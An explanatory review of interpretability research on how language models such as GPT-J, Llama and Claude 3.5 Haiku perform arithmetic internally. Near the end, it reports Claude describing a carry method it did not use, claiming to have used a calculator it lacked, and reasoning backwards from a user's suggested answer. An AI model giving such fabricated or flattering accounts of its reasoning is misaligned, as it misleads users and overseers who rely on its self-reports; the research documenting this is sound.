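The helix describes how GPT-J represents two numbers and their sum, but not how its MLPs compute the sum. To study this step, other researchers found the components that produce the answer and examined their neurons one at a time. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one fires when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180. The researchers think that language models do arithmetic with a large collection of such rules rather than a single algorithm.

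### The route from the numbers to the answer

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced where information about a calculation travels in GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. Each prompt contained two worked examples followed by a question such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" The questions covered all four basic operations and used numbers up to 300. The researchers paired each question with another that had different numbers, then patched the output of every attention layer and every MLP, at every token position, from one run into the other.

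Suppose r is the answer to the question that supplies the patch and r′ is the answer to the question that receives it. If P is a probability before the patch and P* is the same probability after it, the effect of a component is

effect = ½ × [(P*(r) − P(r))/P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′))/P*(r′)]

The effect is large when the patch makes r more likely and r′ less likely. In GPT-J, it was large for the first MLP at the positions of the two numbers, and at the last token for attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this to mean that early MLPs process each number, attention carries the numbers to the last token, and late MLPs there produce the result.

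A patch at a late MLP could work because the MLP's output contains either the two numbers or their result. To tell which, the researchers paired questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching between them should still have an effect if the output contains the numbers, but should change almost nothing if it contains only the result, 32. The table gives the share of all the MLPs' effects, measured on a logarithmic scale, that comes from the later half of the layers at the last token.

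| Model | Answers differ | Answers are the same |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| LLaMA 7B (one-digit answers only) | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat (one-digit answers only) | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The late MLPs therefore mostly add information about the result. The attention layers with the largest effects were about the same in both settings, as expected if they carry the numbers themselves.

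When the answers were the same, the small effect that remained in GPT-J's late MLPs was largest in layers 14 to 18, whereas layers 19 and 20 had the largest effect when the answers differed. This suggests that MLPs 14 to 18 still depend on which two numbers were in the question and that the next two depend mainly on the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark later placed the boundary between building the sum and reading it out at the same layer.

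The late MLPs matter much less when GPT-J doesn't have to calculate. Their share was 8.7% when it only had to repeat a number from the prompt and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact, such as which country Paris is the capital of.

### Finding the important neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside these late MLPs. They studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and the same four operations. They mainly analyzed Llama 3 8B, which answers 97% of the additions, 96% of the subtractions, 84% of the multiplications and 92% of the divisions correctly. They looked for the circuit only on prompts the model answers correctly.

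They first patched whole layers and heads, using the same measure as Stolfo and colleagues, and found a similar route. Three attention heads help with every operation. One in layer 2 attends to the operator, one in layer 15 to the second number and one in layer 16 to the first. With three more heads, the circuit worked well for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needed 20 heads in total.

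To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of each component outside it with that component's average output, then divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit. They rescaled this ratio so that the intact model would score 1 and a model with every component averaged would score 0. The circuit scored 0.96. This measure is lenient, because a model that gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong answer a logit of 20 has a ratio of 0.95 but still answers incorrectly.

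Starting at about layer 16, halfway through Llama, a linear classifier could predict the answer from the vector at the last token. Nikankin and colleagues therefore patched the neurons of the later MLPs one by one. The model still scored high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their averages. The important neurons varied with the operation, and for any two operations, an average of 54% of the neurons important to either were important to both.

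### Five kinds of rule

As in GPT-2 small, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and its activation determines how strongly. The researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, and used the logit lens to see which answers its vector raises. They found five kinds of pattern:

| Kind | When the neuron responds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number in the prompt, or the answer, lies in a certain interval | The answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
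| Remainder | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | A number in the sum leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the answer has certain digits | The answer ends in 64 |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers in the prompt are the same | In subtraction, the neuron raises 0 |
| Several answers | The answer to a division belongs to a small, unrelated set | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

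Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics. A direct heuristic depends on both numbers and raises the logits of matching answers. An indirect heuristic depends on only one number. One number isn't enough to determine the answer, so the heuristic's vector often contains information for later layers to use.

A program then checked every important neuron against every version of these rules. For a rule that fit 9,000 prompts, for example, the program took the 9,000 prompts on which the neuron was most active. It assigned the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of those prompts fit the rule. A neuron could receive several rules, and 91% of the important neurons received at least one.

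This figure may overstate how closely the neurons follow simple rules. About half of all prompts begin with an even number, so a neuron that ignores whether the first number is even would still match that rule about 50% of the time, and a 60% match shows only a mild preference. A 60% match is strong evidence for a rule that few prompts satisfy, such as the two numbers being equal.

Another weakness of the test for direct heuristics is that it can label a neuron by the answers it raises, even if the neuron doesn't fire selectively. Before ranking the prompts, the program multiplies the neuron's activation by the logit that its vector gives to the correct answer. A neuron that fires equally on every prompt but raises the logits of all numbers ending in 8 would therefore count as a neuron for answers ending in 8.

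### How the rules add up to 158

The paper's main example is 226 − 68 = 158. In the first MLP, some of Llama's neurons respond to simple properties of a single number. One fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads later copy information about both numbers and the minus sign to the last token. Neurons in the later MLPs can then respond to combinations of the two numbers.

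One of these neurons, in layer 24, fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. The prompt also fits the rule that the first number is even. This rule doesn't favour 158 by itself, since an even first number can also give an odd answer, as in 226 − 67 = 159, but later neurons can combine it with information about the second number.

No single rule has to identify the answer. The next table illustrates this by combining the range rule with two rules about digits. In this simplified example, each rule adds one point to every number that fits it, whereas Llama's neurons contribute varying amounts.

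| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Last digit is 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three rules. The networks trained on modular addition narrow down their answers similarly, by combining circles that each leave several candidates.

The example also shows that this account doesn't explain how the model computes the properties that the neurons respond to. A neuron can fire only for answers that end in 8 if the model has already worked out the last digit. That takes more work than finding the answer's range, since a weighted sum of the two numbers' sizes gives a rough difference. The neuron in layer 24 also comes well after the point where a classifier can read the answer, so it may be responding to a result that earlier layers have already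 computed.

### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule by setting every neuron with that rule to zero in Llama 3 8B. They used 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that don't, all of which the model normally answers correctly. On the prompts that fit the rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on the others.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" gives two reasons why accuracy didn't collapse. Some neurons fail to fire on prompts that fit their rule, and each prompt fits several rules, so the remaining neurons still raise the right answer's score. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore started from a single prompt, listed all the rules it fits and removed the neurons that match those rules best. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons that match other rules.

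These experiments show that the labels predict which neurons matter for a problem, but they are weaker evidence that the labels explain how the model calculates the answer. Setting a neuron to zero changes little if it was barely active, so removing neurons whose rules don't match the prompt should do little damage under almost any theory of how the active neurons work together.

The researchers also tried to explain Llama's mistakes, using 50 prompts it answers correctly and 50 it doesn't. The prompts with wrong answers fit more neurons' rules on average, which counts against the explanation that too few rules apply to them. The neurons raised the correct answer slightly more on the prompts Llama got right, which fits a second explanation, that they don't raise it enough on the others. This doesn't explain much, because a model that answers incorrectly has, by definition, given the correct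 answer a lower logit than some other number. It would be more useful to know which neurons raised the wrong answer.

### The rules during Pythia's training

The small modular-addition networks first memorized their answers and later switched to a general method. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in Pythia-6.9B by examining saved copies of the model from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic reasonably well, to the last step, 143,000.

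The neurons took on their final rules gradually, and some had them by the earliest copy. Each earlier copy also contained neurons whose rules later disappeared, but neurons that kept their rules to the end accounted for 79% of the rules' contribution on average. Removing the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a prompt's rules reduced accuracy to nearly zero in every copy. The researchers conclude that these neurons were the main mechanism throughout and did not replace an earlier one.

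The copies don't show what happened before step 23,000, when a brief period of memorization would be most likely. Pythia-6.9B also never became good at this task. The finished model answers 30% of the additions and only 4% of the subtractions correctly.

### Separate rules or readings of a circle

Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons as waves, and a neuron with such an input can look as if it follows one of these rules. Suppose the input is a wave of period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 8. Its value is 1 for those sums, 0.81 for sums ending in 7 or 9, and at most 0.31 for all others. If the neuron fires only when the value is above 0.9, a plot of its activity will show it firing only for answers ending in 8. Waves with periods of 2 and 5 can produce remainder rules in the same way, and a position on the line can produce a range rule.

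The two groups can therefore accept each other's observations. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features, but consider them part of a larger mechanism in which many rules use them. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model may use other methods besides the Clock. The two groups disagree about whether the neurons together carry out one general procedure.

If the neurons work together to carry out a single method, they should form groups that share a period and cover the whole circle, so that the same steps work for every pair of numbers. Moving a number's vector around the circle should change the activity of the whole group in a predictable way. If the rules are independent, a model could have good neurons for answers ending in 8 and poor ones for answers ending in 3, and its mistakes should be irregular in the same way. Removing the neurons for one rule can't distinguish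 the two cases, because the model would get worse at answers ending in 8 in either case.

The evidence favours a regular method in GPT-J. A vector computed from the helix formula has most of the effect of the model's own vector, so the neurons that do the addition must be able to use the helix. The model's mistakes are also regular, since most of its wrong answers are off by exactly 10.

Some of the neurons in Llama 3 8B are harder to explain with the helix. One in layer 29 most strongly raises ten multiples of 16, including 192, 288, 384 and 576, and none of the helix's four periods produces this pattern. Another, in layer 31, favours the numbers from 250 to 259 but not 150 to 159, so the period-100 circle can't explain it without the line. A third mainly raises numbers that end in 63 or 64, such as 164, 363 and 464. This could be a digit rule or the peak of a wave with a period of 100.

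The two studies also tested different abilities. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a short instruction and additions of numbers below 100, the only range the helix covers, and it answered 80.5% correctly. It answered 23% of additions correctly on Nikankin and colleagues' prompts, which had no instruction and used numbers up to 300. The studies' evidence also comes mainly from different models. The helix of the sum works best in GPT-J and Pythia and worst in Llama 3.1 8B, while removing neurons according to their rules has a stronger effect in Llama 3 70B than in GPT-J or Pythia.

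*Arithmetic in the Wild* identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama that provide the best evidence that the rule and circle accounts describe one computation at two levels. Each neuron alone looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules, but the outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a position on a circle.

This reconciles the two accounts of much of what the neurons represent, but not of how they combine the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the trigonometric step in GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues' claim that there is no general algorithm is equally hard to establish by studying neurons one at a time, because each neuron in the modular-addition networks is also crude and the exact method appears only when the neurons are summed.

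### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If the rules belong to the calculation rather than to a particular kind of prompt, the same neurons should also be active when the problem is in words. Stolfo and colleagues found an early indication of this in layer 19 of GPT-J, where half of the 400 most important neurons were the same for numbers written as digits and as words. The overlap with the neurons most important for recalling facts was about 10%, which is what chance would give.

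Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this more thoroughly in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama 3.2 models. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as short word problems. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, solved 21% of the multiplications when they were written as symbols, 48% as word problems and 73% as code.

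For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The three lists overlapped most when limited to the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and overlapped less as they grew longer. The most important neurons therefore tend to be shared across formats, while less important ones are more format-specific.

The researchers then kept only the shared neurons and set the others in the later MLPs to their averages. For addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B, keeping 100 to 500 neurons per layer gave nearly the full score. Removing the shared neurons quickly lowered the score, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The shared neurons are therefore necessary and sufficient within the later MLPs, as long as attention and the earlier layers work normally.

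Another experiment used calculations that Llama 3 8B solves in one format but not in another. Copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer at the last token from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures arise because the same circuit is in a different state, not because the model uses another circuit. The experiment shows that these neurons can deliver an answer in either format, but not where the failed run went wrong. In the successful run, the neurons already contain the right answer, so copying them may simply insert it into the other run. The error could have occurred much earlier, for instance when the model had to work out from a story which numbers to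 add.

Naganna and colleagues also used the labelling method described above to check whether each neuron follows the same rules in every format. In Llama 3 8B, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same rule types in all three formats, though the figure was 53.9% for addition. Still, on average, 75% of the rule types that a neuron had in either of two formats appeared in both.

For additions written in symbols, the shared neurons of Llama 3 8B had 1,813 labels about the answer and 491 about the numbers in the prompt. This would make sense if many of these neurons respond to a sum that other neurons have already computed. The labelling method probably exaggerates the difference, because it relies partly on which answers the neurons make more likely.

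### Arithmetic and grammar

Digits and words could also share neurons because the model uses the same components for almost everything. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared arithmetic with grammar and vocabulary tasks in three Qwen3 models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They used EAP-IG, the method from the Pythia study of years, to find the 2.5% of connections that matter most for each task. They then tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task while all other connections carried values from a corrupted prompt.

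The circuits for calculating with digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and with words ("two times one plus three") were relatively similar and behaved alike across tasks. The circuit for only spelling out the same expression was different, so the circuit depends more on the task than on the symbols in the prompt. Arithmetic circuits generally did poorly on grammar, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and grammar circuits generally did poorly on arithmetic.

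The separation is incomplete, since in Llama 3.1 8B the circuit for spelling out an expression could also calculate reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect that spelling requires fewer than 2.5% of the connections, so a circuit of that size includes unrelated ones. They also warn that two circuits with few connections in common can still depend on the same important ones. Their main tests cover only the first token of each answer, and Qwen3 and Gemma 2 use a separate token for each digit.

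To solve 6 + 2 * 5, a person would first decide to multiply 2 by 5. The researchers found a circuit for naming the part of an expression that should be calculated first, but it couldn't do the whole calculation, and the circuit for calculating couldn't fully replace it. They suggest that the models may combine several terms at once, perhaps with simple rules of the kind Nikankin and colleagues describe. This is only a hypothesis, because a model could follow the correct order of operations without using the components it needs to name the first step.

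### When the answer appears

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) followed the calculation through all 44 layers of GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 20 billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =" and applied the logit lens at the last token after each attention layer and each MLP.

From about layer 9, number tokens appear among the likely predictions, but they have little to do with the answer. After some attention layers, such as 9, 12, 14 and 21, numbers receive 87 to 99% of the probability. The two numbers from the prompt are sometimes the top predictions after an attention layer but never after an MLP, which fits the division of roles between attention and MLPs that Stolfo and colleagues found. For sums with larger numbers, the correct answer appears among the likely predictions only from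 around layers 35 to 40 and becomes the top prediction only in the last layer. For sums below 100, it can appear as early as layer 26. GPT-2 XL, which can't do these sums without fine-tuning, doesn't show such a clear division between attention and MLPs.

When the logit lens showed one of the two numbers as the top prediction, it usually didn't show the other. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model treats one number as the input to a function and gradually transforms the other into the result. The missing number could also be present in a form that the lens can't read, and they acknowledge that the model must hold it implicitly.

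Their own patching experiments show that the lens can reveal information many layers after it reaches the last token. In the lens, the plus sign becomes the top prediction only after attention layer 37. But when they replaced the output of attention layer 14 with the output from a subtraction, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30 percentage points, so information about the operator had reached the last token more than 20 layers earlier. The answer may also be present well before the lens shows it. Naganna and colleagues trained a classifier for each layer of Llama 3 8B, and from layer 19 of 32 the classifiers predicted the right answer more than half the time, whether the problem was written in symbols, words or code.

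## Approximate and exact addition side by side in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The labels that Nikankin and colleagues gave to Llama's neurons don't show which neurons feed which. Two papers that Anthropic published together in March 2025 trace such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and applies it to the sum 36 + 59. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) follows the same addition features into other kinds of text. According to both papers, Claude estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit along separate pathways, then combines the two.

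### A readable stand-in for the MLPs

Single neurons in a language model are hard to label because they often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, which works like the transcoder for GPT-2 small's MLP 10 but approximates all the MLPs together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token.

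Replacing Claude's MLPs with these features gives a replacement model that is easier to interpret but less accurate. For each prompt they study, the researchers add back the part of each MLP output that the features miss, as a fixed amount, and fix the attention weights at their values in Claude. The corrected model then gives exactly Claude's output on that prompt, though not necessarily by the same steps.

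With attention fixed, the direct effect of an earlier feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The input to a feature is the sum of all the effects that reach it. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects, from the tokens of one prompt to the predicted answer. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program keeps only those that influence the answer most. The researchers group features with similar roles by hand. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, describes them as hypotheses about a circuit, which interventions can test.

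### Plotting a feature over 10,000 sums

To find out what the addition features do, the researchers ran Claude on 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=", one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Claude answered all of them correctly. For each feature, they plotted its activity at the equals sign, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. The shape of the plot shows which property of the sum the feature responds to:

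| Pattern in the plot | What the feature responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One band parallel to an axis | Approximate size of one number | Near 59 |
| Lines parallel to an axis, ten apart | Last digit of one number | Ends in 9 |
| One diagonal band | Approximate size of the sum | Near 92 |
| Diagonal lines, ten apart | Last digit of the sum | Ends in 5 |
| A patch | Approximate sizes of both numbers | Near 36 and near 60 |
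| A grid of points | Last digits of both numbers | 6 and 9 |

The plots prevent mistakes that researchers can easily make when they see only examples of text in which a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next in the examples. The two look quite different on a plot, since 200 of the 10,000 pairs have last digits 6 and 9, in either order, while 1,000 have a sum ending in 5.

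### From 36 and 59 to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 begins with features for each number's approximate size and last digit. On the size pathway, features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit pathway, a feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds one for adding such a number. That feature feeds another for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path of medium precision, which helps narrow down the size. Features for sums ending in 95 combine the results, and Claude answers 95.

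The estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the true sum, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 92 gives 95, the closest of them. A larger error would make the answer wrong by ten, as GPT-J's wrong answers most often are. This split between an approximate sum and an exact last digit resembles the one between slow and fast waves in GPT-2 XL.

The method also needs no separate step for carrying. In the method taught at school, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, then carry the 1 to the tens column. The size pathway uses the approximate values of the full numbers 36 and 59, so its estimate already includes that extra ten.

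### Why there is a step in between

Ameisen and colleagues call the features that respond to a combination of both numbers lookup-table features, and they explain why the replacement model needs them. When information about the two numbers first meets at the equals sign, the input to a feature is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. For any numbers x, y, z and w, it follows that

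input(x, y) + input(z, w) = input(x, w) + input(z, y)

Suppose a feature's input is the sum of one contribution from each number, and the feature is active whenever that input is above zero. To detect sums of 5, it must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the inputs for these two cases add up to a positive total. The cases 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions and have the same total, so the feature must also be active for at least one of them, even though their sums are 4 and 6. A feature therefore can't go straight from the two numbers to a general property of their sum. Lookup-table features each cover a narrower set of cases, and a sum feature can then combine the cases with the same result.

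### Suppressing one pathway at a time

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions in Claude itself. They took one group of features at a time and set its activity to the negative of its normal value:

| Suppressed features | Result |
|---|---|
| Last digit of 36 | Claude answers 98 |
| Last digit of 59 | Claude answers 91 |
| Approximate sizes of the two numbers | The estimate of the sum weakens, but the last-digit pathway doesn't |
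| Adding 6 and 9 | Claude's predictions spread over a range of about 5 numbers |
| Sums ending in 95 | Claude's predictions spread over a wider range |

Suppressing either last digit weakened the whole last-digit pathway but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, which is good evidence that the pathways are largely separate. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits of the answers. Suppressing the 6 gave 98, which looks as if Claude had kept the nineties and added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But by the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and it gave 91.

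These interventions are also rather forceful, because they give features negative values. A feature's activity is normally zero or positive, so this puts the model in a state it doesn't reach by itself. The researchers say that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They also choose the range of layers where the intervention has the largest effect. Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic. If the graph directly connects one feature to the next, suppressing the first almost has to weaken the second, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. The effects further along, especially those on the answer, are therefore a better test of the graph.

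### Connections that don't depend on the prompt

Those experiments cover one sum, so to see whether the model uses the same structure for other sums, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt. Most of the 30 million features have some weight between them even if they are never active together, so the researchers included only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums.

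Most of the remaining connections made sense given the features' plots. For example, features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed features for answers ending in 5. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last layers. Ameisen and colleagues say this turns Nikankin and colleagues' "bag of heuristics" into a graph of heuristics, in which simple rules about the two numbers build up to more specific rules about the answer. The weights cover only direct connections at one token position, so they leave out what attention heads carry between positions.

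Anthropic's researchers found the same families of features in a small 18-layer research model. Its features were less precise than Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which may be why it answered only 98.6% of the sums correctly.

### The 6-plus-9 feature in a journal citation

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for passages where the 6-plus-9 feature was active, and many of those passages contained no written sum. One was a table of astronomical observations in which earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45. Another was a table of monthly costs that rose by roughly $9,000, from $26,880 to $35,820, and 26 plus 9 is 35.

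The main example is a citation of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* that stops just before the year of publication. If a journal publishes one volume a year, the year is the volume number plus the year before the first volume. For *Polymer*, that is 36 + 1959 = 1995. The attribution graph contains five features that also appear in the graphs for plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year that ends in 0.

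Suppressing the 6-plus-9 feature changed Claude's prediction, mostly through the sum features that come after it. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead of 1995. This is a more convincing test than suppression, because the replacement has to produce a particular digit. It also shows that the feature works in prompts without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues leave for later work how Claude recognizes that a citation calls for addition and how it finds the numbers to add.

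Claude can also use the same addition features when a sum is only one step in a longer calculation. When it completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 raise the logit of 9, as they would in a plain sum. Together with features that respond to the type of expression, they also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

### Claude's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for 36 + 59 in a chat, then asked how it had got the answer. Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer, they found the same features as in the plain sum, including those for approximate size.

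*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's blog post about the two papers, suggests that the mismatch may arise because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them in a single step. This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers traced how Claude produced the answer but not how it produced the explanation.

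The example is good evidence that a model can give a correct answer and a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it computed the answer. But it is only one exchange about one sum, and the explanation is partly right, since Claude does seem to combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. The graph shows no carry, but it doesn't capture everything Claude does. The question is also ambiguous. A person who had estimated the answer might also reply with the school method, because it is easy for someone else to check.

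A model that writes out its steps before answering can use them to produce the answer, so the example doesn't show that written reasoning is always unrelated to the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues found cases where Claude's written steps matched its calculation and cases where they didn't. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as it had written. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. When the user suggested an answer to a similar problem, Claude worked backwards from the suggestion to find a value for the cosine that would lead to it.

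### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, so they don't show how often such a clear explanation is possible. Even in these cases, the researchers believe they have found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to the blog post, understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words takes a person a few hours.

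The replacement model is also a fairly rough copy. Its normalized error in reproducing Claude's MLP outputs was 21.7%. The replacement for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%, but without the corrections for individual prompts, it predicted the same next token as the original in only half of a set of moderately difficult cases. With the corrections, its response one layer after an intervention was close to the original's, but the differences grew with each further layer.

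The diagram for 36 + 59 is simpler still, because the researchers left out many features in the full graph that only indicate that the prompt is about mathematics or raise the logits of numbers in general. They didn't test whether the features in the diagram are enough to produce 95. Because the method fixes the attention weights, it can't explain why attention heads move information about the two numbers to the equals sign.

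### A memorized table or a calculation on circles

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers. The lookup-table features fit this conclusion but don't prove it. The argument about sums ending in 5 applies to the transcoder's features, so the replacement model needs lookup-table features even if Claude finds the last digit of 6 + 9 another way, such as by adding angles.

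A transcoder may also divide one continuous shape into many features. Gurnee and colleagues found this in Claude's line-length counting, where ten features each cover part of the same curve. The features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 could likewise be pieces of a calculation on a circle of period 10. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the lookup-table features as an example of how finely transcoders can divide a computation.

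Ameisen and colleagues see their features as consistent with the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed, and they don't claim to have found the simplest way to divide up the computation. But they found some features that don't fit regular waves, such as one for answers that start with 9. Another raises the logits of "simple" numbers, which include small numbers, multiples of 100 and a few others such as 360.

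Addition features in Llama 3.1 8B can be checked against earlier work, because *Arithmetic in the Wild* had already traced much of the model's addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied a transcoder for the same layer and identified 87 features for addition, most of which correspond to single neurons. Ablating all 87 lowered accuracy on sums of numbers from 1 to 99 from about 94% to 30.6%, close to the 23.6% that remained without the 28 neurons. But suppressing one group of these features had no noticeable effect, although they were active on the sums. The paper concludes that this group is probably a product of incomplete training. A feature's plot can therefore show a pattern even when the feature plays no part in the model's addition.

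### Repeats in open models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) is the closest repeat of the Claude study, and it is also in Llama. It used the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder to trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds numbers from 0 to 99. It found neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of the sum, as in Claude, and another in layer 21 that responds to whether the sum is odd or even. Nikankin and colleagues had already found neurons of this kind, but the new study also measured how they contribute to the answer. Since it found digit neurons without a replacement model, features for the digits of a sum can't just be a side effect of training one.

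Like Claude, Llama reuses its addition mechanism for other tasks, such as counting months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* calls Llama's mechanism an "addition module".

Baeumel and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, and Gemma 2 9B all process different digit positions separately when they add. The Llama and OLMo models do this even though their tokenizers don't split short numbers into digits. Claude's last-digit pathway fits this pattern, but its other pathway estimates the sum as a whole.

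Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* applied cross-layer transcoders to the greater-than task in GPT-2. It reports that the method found interesting structure with little human guidance, but it also reports signs that transcoders may divide a mechanism differently from the way the model does.

There seems to be no attribution-graph study of addition in Gemma or Qwen, though Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software in May 2025 for making these graphs for popular open models.

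No well-known study explains how any Claude model after 3.5 Haiku adds, although one may exist. *AI-rithmetic* tested Claude Opus 4.1 on sums of numbers with up to 100 digits, but it examined only the model's answers. The two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't solve such sums by themselves, because a rough size and a last digit don't determine most of the digits in between.
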